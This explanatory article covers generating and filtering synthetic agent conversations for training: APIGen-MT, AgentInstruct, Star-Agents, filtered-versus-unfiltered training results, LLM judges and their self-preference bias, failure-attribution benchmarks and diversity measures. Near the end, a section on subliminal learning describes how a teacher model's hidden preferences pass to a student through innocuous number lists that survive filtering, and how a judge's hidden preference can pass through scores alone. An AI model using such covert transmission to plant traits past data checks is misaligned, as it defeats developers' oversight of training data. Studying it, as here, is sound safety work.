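Two models hold the conversation only after this. One plays the customer and reveals the request gradually, without knowing which tools exist. The other, GPT-4o, plays the agent. Simulated customers can drift from their instructions or let the agent mislead them, so the program generates four candidates for each customer message, has a model score them and uses the best. This is also a filter, but it works on single messages during the conversation.

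Prabhakar and colleagues tested this method on τ-bench's shop tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the average success rate over five trials rose from 62.8% to 67.0%, and the variance between trials fell from 11.1 to 2.6. An unreliable simulated customer can therefore make an agent look worse and less consistent than it is.

The program keeps a finished conversation only if the final records match the blueprint and the agent gave the expected information. It attempts each task up to three times and keeps every distinct successful conversation.

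### Pass rates and benchmark scores

About 70% of blueprints passed, compared with 28% without the feedback rounds. The 70% includes blueprints that failed at first and passed after revision, so the saving in computing time is smaller than readers might infer from it. Prabhakar and colleagues don't give separate pass rates for the automatic checks and the committee.

The pass rate for the simulated conversations was 67%. If that is the rate per attempt, each successful conversation took about 1.5 attempts. The kept conversations averaged seven tool calls and six customer turns.

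Prabhakar and colleagues do not report any human check of the finished conversations. For APIGen, an earlier version that handled single requests, three people inspected 600 examples and found minor problems in 28, or 4.7%. More can go wrong in a conversation than in a single request, so that rate may not apply here.

The researchers then fine-tuned open models on the conversations, along with other data on tool use. The table shows the share of τ-bench tasks that each model completed:

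| Model | Shop | Airline | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 24.4% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Salesforce's 32B model | 64.3% | 45.0% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.4% | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| Salesforce's 70B model | 67.1% | 45.2% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 43.0% | 52.9% |

Both Salesforce models did slightly better on average than GPT-4o, which had played the agent in their training conversations. Filtering may be part of the reason, because the models learned only from GPT-4o's successes. But they were also trained with the benchmark's tools and company rules, and GPT-4o may not have been.

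The large gains can't be credited to generation or filtering alone, because Prabhakar and colleagues didn't train a model on the rejected and kept conversations together. They suggest that the failures might be useful in future training. The other training data also contributed an unknown amount to the scores.

### Two earlier systems

Microsoft's *AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024) is an older example of agents producing training data on a large scale. It starts with ordinary documents and code. One group of agents rewrites a document into a more useful form, such as an argument or a debate. Another writes questions or tasks based on it, and a third makes these harder. The system produced about 22 million prompt-response pairs covering 17 skills.

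Mitra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on 3.8 million existing pairs to make Orca-2.5, and another on those plus the 22 million new pairs to make Orca-3. Orca-2.5 scored 42.7 on AGIEval, a collection of human exams, and Orca-3 scored 56.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 74.3 and 83.1. The two models scored about the same on GPQA's difficult science questions.

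Microsoft's *Orca-AgentInstruct* reports that its model, Orca-3, improved on Mistral's own instruction-tuned model by 54% on GSM8K. The improvement over Orca-2.5 is 12%. The comparison with Orca-2.5 shows that the generated data helped, although Orca-3 also had nearly seven times as much data. It doesn't show whether filtering helped, because both models used all the data in their sets.

*Star-Agents* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) separates generation from selection. Ten pairs of language models rewrote examples from an existing dataset, with one model in each pair rewriting the question and the other writing an answer. For each original example, the program kept the rewritten version with the highest score.

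The score combines difficulty and quality. To estimate difficulty, the program measures how predictable the answer is with and without the question, for both a small model and a large one. It favours examples that are much harder for the small model. It multiplies the difference in difficulty between the two models by a judge's verdict on the new answer, which is 1 if it is better than a reference answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse.

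Zhou, Tang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a very small model, on each version of the data. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training data | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Original examples | 3.73 |
| Rewritten examples, chosen at random | 3.62 |
| Rewritten examples, chosen by score | 3.97 |
| The same, using the most successful pairs more often | 4.17 |

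Generation alone made the model slightly worse. Selection then raised its score by 0.35, and changing which models did the writing added the last 0.20. The choice of filter also mattered, since a simpler difficulty score used by itself gave a result of 3.26, worse than choosing at random. The researchers tested the method only on single questions and answers, not on conversations.

### Training on filtered and unfiltered data

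A filtered dataset is usually smaller than the original, so it is fairer to compare it with a random sample than with the full dataset. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues collected about 20,000 runs by tool-using agents, scored the process in each one, and trained models on either the top-ranked runs or a random sample. The selected runs had to be both correct and well reasoned, so part of any benefit may have come from leaving out failures.

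The process score combines four ratings of each turn, each between 0 and 1: how well the turn serves the goal (*g*), how efficient it is (*e*), how well it uses information (*i*) and whether the agent checks its results (*v*). The formula is *g* × (0.4*e* + 0.4*i* + 0.2*v*). A turn with full marks for everything else but none for checking scores 0.8. A turn that pursues an irrelevant goal scores 0, however efficient it is.

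Models trained on the selected runs solved a larger share of tasks at least once in three attempts, by 10 to 19 percentage points across the three model sizes tested. This is the strongest result for filtering. However, ClawTrack's benchmark normally requires a good process score as well as a good outcome, so the filter may have selected partly for the same qualities that the benchmark measures.

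Filtering helped less in another comparison with random samples. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), GPT-4o mini, the model that ConvoGen used as its judge, selected examples of instructions and responses. A model trained on 4,000 of these did better than one trained on a random sample and about as well as one trained on the full set, which was more than twice as large. No filtered set beat the full one, so the main benefit of filtering here was shorter training time.

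Other researchers compared all the runs their agents produced with only those that passed a filter. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) studied agents that work at a computer's command line and used a program to verify their results. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) studied agents that use websites and filtered their runs with an LLM judge. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) also studied command-line agents. They tried keeping only the runs that finished and, where tests were available, only those that passed.

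| Data and filter | Runs before | Runs after | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Terminal-Universe*, easier tasks | 35,100 | 25,400 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| *Terminal-Universe*, harder tasks | 7,100 | 3,500 | 53.2 | 55.4 |
| Website tasks | 2,999 | 2,322 | 37.0 | 41.5 |
| Pi and colleagues, adapted problems, finished runs | 226,313 | 196,940 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| Pi and colleagues, new tasks, finished runs | 264,207 | 104,603 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
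| Pi and colleagues, new tasks, passed tests | 264,207 | 83,448 | 12.4 | 5.1 |

The gains in the first three rows are modest. For *Terminal-Universe*, they are no larger than the stated margins of two to three points. The gain on website tasks is 17 extra successes out of 381, which could also be partly chance. Still, the models did at least as well with up to half of the data removed.

The losses in the last two rows are much larger. Pi and colleagues suggest that the filters removed too much data, and that failed runs can teach a model what errors look like and how to recover from them. Their other results suggest that the amount of data doesn't fully explain the losses. One unfiltered part of the new tasks, with 139,841 runs, scored 12.4 by itself, as high as the full set. There were about three quarters as many finished runs, but they scored only about half as much.

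The filter may have removed too many hard tasks or useful recoveries. It may also have removed more runs from the better part of the data, since the other part scored only 6.2 by itself. Faulty tests could also have rejected correct work, because a language model wrote the tests and the new tasks had no verified solutions. Training on a random sample of 83,448 runs would have helped separate these explanations.

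Filtering individual steps may preserve the useful parts of a flawed run. *WebSTAR* (2025) started with successful runs and graded each action. It left the wrong actions in the text the model reads, so the model could learn to recover from them, but didn't train the model to produce them. This used about half as much data as training on every step and led to consistently higher scores. *ToolMind*, by Yang, Le and colleagues, uses the same idea, with models playing the user, the assistant and the tools.

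The criterion a filter uses can matter as much as its strictness. In the RSI-Dojo experiments, a model trained on runs chosen for good behaviour scored 30.7 overall, while one trained on runs chosen for good outcomes scored 26.1. But the model trained on good outcomes improved in eight of the 12 settings and the one trained on good behaviour in seven, so neither filter was better everywhere.

None of these comparisons uses AutoGen conversations, and most involve one agent working with a computer or a website. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies assistants that help users complete tasks, comes closest to ordinary dialogue. Its filter removes malformed actions and repeated uses of a tool that keeps returning the same result. Most models improved when trained on the filtered data, one of them by up to seven points. They also took fewer steps,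 so the filter probably made them less repetitive.

### Why social conversation is harder to filter

When a customer asks APIGen-MT's agent to cancel an order, the program can check whether the order is cancelled. The check still works if the agent uses different words or looks things up in a different sequence. *WRIT* (2026), a later system for generating customer conversations, also relies on a known correct outcome.

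When two of ConvoGen's characters chat about their hobbies, they have no set outcome to reach. They might agree, argue or change the subject, and any of these could make a good conversation. A program could check some details, such as whether a character gives the right age or mentions a memory from its description, but it can't easily check whether a joke suits the character or whether the other character's reaction is believable.

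*DICE-BENCH* (2025) filters conversations among several people, although these also contain requests for tools. GPT-4o rates each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including how human it sounds and whether the speakers stay in character. The researchers use an average of 4 as the cut-off and also check that the conversation is of the intended type. They then apply fixed rules and further criteria, with human checks at both stages.

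Filtering by average score can let through a conversation with a serious fault. For example, a conversation that scores 1 for staying in character and 5 for everything else averages 4.3, which is above the cut-off. Setting a separate minimum for each quality would prevent this but discard more conversations. Even that might make little difference for ConvoGen, because its judge's scores are high.

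Filtering for quality can also make social conversations too similar. A judge that prefers clear, friendly and complete replies may reject interruptions, misunderstandings and one-word answers, which are all common when people talk. This matters less for a task such as cancelling an order, which may have only one right result. For social dialogue, the developer also wants variety, which can only be measured by comparing conversations.

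Developers could borrow part of APIGen-MT's blueprint by specifying a few events that must happen in a social conversation. For example, one character might have to learn that the other is moving to another city and change a weekend plan because of it. A judge could check whether each event occurred, which should be easier than rating the whole conversation. People would still need to read a sample of the conversations to check whether they sound natural.

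## Faults that pass a filter

Even a fairly accurate filter leaves some faulty conversations in the data. As an illustration, suppose agents generate 1,000 conversations, 200 of them faulty, and an LLM judge checks them with 77% recall and 83% precision. The judge in the MAST study achieved these figures, but it was labelling individual failure modes rather than judging whole conversations.

The judge finds 154 of the 200 faulty conversations. These are 83% of the conversations it rejects, so it rejects about 185, including 31 good ones. About 815 conversations remain, 46 of them faulty. The share of faulty conversations falls from 20% to 5.6%.

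A developer can't assume that the same judge will be 83% precise on other data. In this example, it wrongly rejects 31 of the 800 good conversations, or about 4%. If that rate and the recall stay the same, precision depends heavily on how common the faults are:

| Faulty conversations per 1,000 | Faulty ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Precision | Faulty share after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
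| 500 | 385 | 19 | 95% | 19.3% |
| 200 | 154 | 31 | 83% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 39 | 37 | 51% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 8 | 38 | 17% | 0.2% |

A better prompt makes a later filter less worthwhile, because the judge has fewer faulty conversations to find and more good ones to reject by mistake. In the last row, the developer discards 38 good conversations to remove eight bad ones.

A second, equally accurate judge would find about 35 of the 46 remaining faulty conversations if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's.

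### Judges that disagree or favour their own model

Different judges can classify the same failure differently. Ma and colleagues, who ran the MAESTRO tests, had three models judge the same final responses, using the same correct answers and list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but not on what had gone wrong. In one run, the system replied that its tools couldn't determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as an empty answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a wrong fact.

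This matters little if the filter discards every failure, but it matters a lot if the developer uses the labels to decide which prompt to fix. Judges can also be wrong about whether a run succeeded. If a MAESTRO run timed out in a review loop, a judge that reads the record afterwards may still count it as a success because the record contains the correct answer. The loop would then enter the training data as an example of good work.

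A judge may also favour text from its own model or a close relative, a bias called self-preference. ConvoGen was exposed to this risk because GPT-4o mini scored conversations by GPT-4o. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used a Llama model to sort answers from Qwen, Gemma and Ministral, so that no model judged its own family. ConvoGen's researchers could have measured the bias by having judges from several families score the same conversations, then comparing each judge's scores with human ratings. Using a judge from another family wouldn't remove a preference that most models share, such as one for long and polite replies.

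### Finding the turn to cut

Later turns in a rejected conversation often depend on the bad one, so deleting only that turn may not remove the error, even if most turns are fine. In the earlier example where a search tool returns 241 rebounds, deleting the search agent's message would leave the analyst's calculation and the planner's answer, both based on 241. The program would have to regenerate everything after the deleted message.

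A filter would also have to cut in the right place. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can find that place. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and other tools. Magentic-One produced 58 of them, which average about 52 steps. The other 126 average about nine steps and come from teams that CaptainAgent, a tool in AG2, assembled automatically for each question.

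Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the "decisive error", which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. For example, if a search agent misreads a date but soon corrects it, and the planner later omits a requirement, the planner's mistake is decisive. The experts spent 84 hours on the labels. They were unsure about 15–30% of their first choices and discussed these until they agreed.

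Zhang and colleagues then tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. One gave the model the whole log at once, another showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and the third had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. Giving it the whole log was best for naming the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the decisive error, but its accuracy of 14.2% was barely better than the 12% or so expected by chance. On the longest logs, all three methods scored close to 0%.

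The methods' labels were unreliable on individual runs but more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use that result to choose which agent's prompt to rewrite.

### Progress in 2026

Newer methods are much more accurate. Most of them reorganise or shorten the log before a model chooses a step:

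- DuoTrace, from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), learns what successful runs look like and picks out the fifth of steps that seem most unusual.
- Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have a model map which steps influenced later ones, then work backwards from the failure.
- EMFA, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), traces how errors spread and searches separately for loops.
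- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final result and follow handoffs and repeated details back through the log.

The table shows how often each method was right on Who&When:

| Method and model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best of the three 2025 methods, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
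| EMFA, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| DuoTrace, Qwen3.5-plus | 72.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |

DuoTrace has the best overall figure for finding the step, 50.0%. The results aren't strictly comparable, though, because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each question, while neither EMFA nor Bakish and colleagues did. There are also only 58 long logs, so the four newer results in the last column represent 17 to 19 steps found each. RAFFLES, an older method, found 21 when Luo and colleagues reran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

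Part of the progress comes from better models. When Bakish and colleagues simply gave Claude Opus 5 the whole log, it found the decisive step in 46.4% of the short runs, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in 2025. But according to *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still miss the decisive step in about half of failed runs. Long runs also remain difficult. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' best result was 23.6%, and their method came within five steps of the error only 36.2% of the time.

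If a program deleted the turn such a method named, about half of the edited conversations would lose some other turn and still contain the decisive error. These tests also start with runs known to have failed, whereas a filter must first find the failed runs.

Some of the measured accuracy may not come from understanding the conversation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step can inflate scores, and recommends comparing each method with a guess based on position alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), always guessing the fourth turn was right for 42 of 163 failures. GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier based on the words in each turn were each right for 82. They were both right for only 36 of the same failures, so GPT-4.1 was doing something different from the classifier.

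### Whether there is one bad turn

A single correct label may not exist. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled every step in 289 runs, also from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which steps caused the failure, partly because experts can have different ideas of a good plan. If an agent writes code before searching the web, an expert who would have searched first may consider that a mistake, while another expert finds it reasonable.

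The researchers argue that benchmarks with one right answer make models look worse than they are. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. That could help a developer looking for ideas, but a program that edits conversations still needs to choose one place to cut.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard it can be to choose which step to correct. Magentic-One had to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and at step 12 the assistant made up a solution from them. The team answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. Wang and colleagues' method attributes the failure to step 12, because correcting that step improved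 the outcome most. Someone editing the conversation might reasonably start at step 8 instead, where the problem first became visible.

### Good conversations that are too alike

A dataset can be poor even if every conversation in it is good. For example, in 400 of 500 dialogues where two friends discuss a problem, one friend might be nervous about a new job while the other offers encouragement. Each dialogue might be natural, polite and true to its characters, so a judge that reads them one at a time would have no reason to reject any. Similarly, several of Anthropic's agents chose the same title, which nobody could tell from reading a single story.

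The compression ratio and Self-BLEU can detect repeated wording across a dataset, and would have suited ConvoGen. Distinct-*n*, an even simpler measure, divides the number of different word sequences of length *n* by the total number of such sequences in the dataset. It tends to fall as a dataset grows, so developers should compare samples of the same size.

None of these would reliably detect the same story told in different words. To find such repeats, a program can convert each conversation into a vector that represents its meaning, then calculate the cosine similarity between every pair. The average similarity may hide a cluster of near-copies, so the program can also compare each conversation with its closest neighbour.

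The Vendi score converts such similarities into an effective number of different items. If 400 of the 500 dialogues were identical, and the other 100 were completely unlike them and one another, the score would be only about 4, because copies of one dialogue make up most of the dataset.

A filter can make a dataset more uniform by removing unusual conversations. Suppose 900 of 1,000 good dialogues are ordinary and 100 are unusual, perhaps because they contain interruptions or end in an unresolved argument. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the unusual ones, 873 and 70 remain. The judge has rejected fewer than 6% of the dialogues, but the unusual share has fallen from 10% to 7.4%. If a developer trained a model on the result, used it to generate the next dataset and filtered again, the share could fall further. After five rounds of filtering, it would be only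 about 2%, assuming that each model reproduces the mix it was trained on.

DuoTrace has a similar weakness because it looks for steps that differ from those in successful runs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges that harmless but unusual steps can score highly, while failures that resemble normal behaviour can be missed. Comparing the discarded conversations with the kept ones would help show whether a filter removes one kind of conversation more than others.

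### Traits that survive filtering

Some faults leave no visible sign in the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the basic experiment, the researchers use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and filter out any output that isn't a correctly formatted list. They then fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. A second student, trained on numbers from a model with no such prompt, serves as a control.

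The filter was not especially lenient, since it removed 23–38% of the data in the original number experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The remaining data contained only numbers, so a human reader or an LLM judge would have found no mention of an animal.

Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller open models and added actors and politicians. Each teacher produced 30,000 lists of numbers, of which the researchers kept 10,000. In one case, the control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student trained on numbers from a teacher with a Trump prompt named him in about 78%.

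The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a teacher model that preferred pandas from those of an ordinary teacher. Given one list from each, it would correctly identify the panda-preferring teacher's list about 53% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so a filter based on this classifier would have been almost useless.

The effect is far from universal. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the matching numbers. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves generally transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites an argument that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

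The most important limit for developers is that the teacher and student usually need to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when they do, but cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a wide range of questions. Conversations on many topics may resemble that case more than lists of numbers do.

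A filter might even introduce a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, and a judge with a hidden preference scored each one. The preference reached the student through the scores alone. When the judge had the same preference but was built on a different model, the researchers detected no transfer. Keeping or discarding a conversation conveys less information than a detailed score, so the risk from an ordinary filter is probably smaller. That risk is still a reason to use a judge from a different model family than the student.

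These experiments did not use AutoGen conversations, so the risk for synthetic dialogue is uncertain. ConvoGen gives its agents personalities through system messages, much as the researchers gave their teachers preferences. But it uses hundreds of different characters, whose traits would probably cancel out to some extent. A trait that comes from the underlying model, or from an instruction in every agent's prompt, would not.

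Testing the trained model can reveal problems that inspecting the data cannot. In van der Weijden and colleagues' animal experiments, Qwen's share of valid answers fell from about 99% to 50% after it trained on numbers from the animal-loving teachers, a drop that a developer could not have predicted from the numbers themselves.

### When an imperfect filter helps

A filter, even an inaccurate one, reduces the share of faulty conversations if it rejects a larger fraction of the faulty ones than of the good ones. For example, suppose a weak judge rejects 40% of faulty conversations and 20% of good ones. From 200 faulty and 800 good conversations, it would keep 120 and 640, reducing the faulty share from 20% to 15.8%. It would also discard 160 good conversations, which may be acceptable if more are easy to generate.

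A cleaner dataset doesn't necessarily produce a better model, however, as the mixed results of training on filtered data suggest. The filter is more likely to help if the good conversations it rejects are easy to replace and not all of one kind. Its effect also depends on which faults remain.

Suppose the 200 faulty conversations in the first example consist of 150 with loops and 50 with false figures. The judge could reach its 77% recall by finding 143 of the loops and only 11 of the false figures. Loops would nearly disappear from the dataset, but 39 of the remaining 815 conversations (4.8%) would contain false figures, compared with 5% originally. A model trained on the data might learn little from the false figures if they were all different, but if one faulty tool produced the same error each time, the model could learn it as a fact.

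Data for testing models needs stricter checks than data for training them. If 5.6% of the reference answers in a test were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 94.4%. A two-point difference between two strong models could then come entirely from the wrong reference answers.
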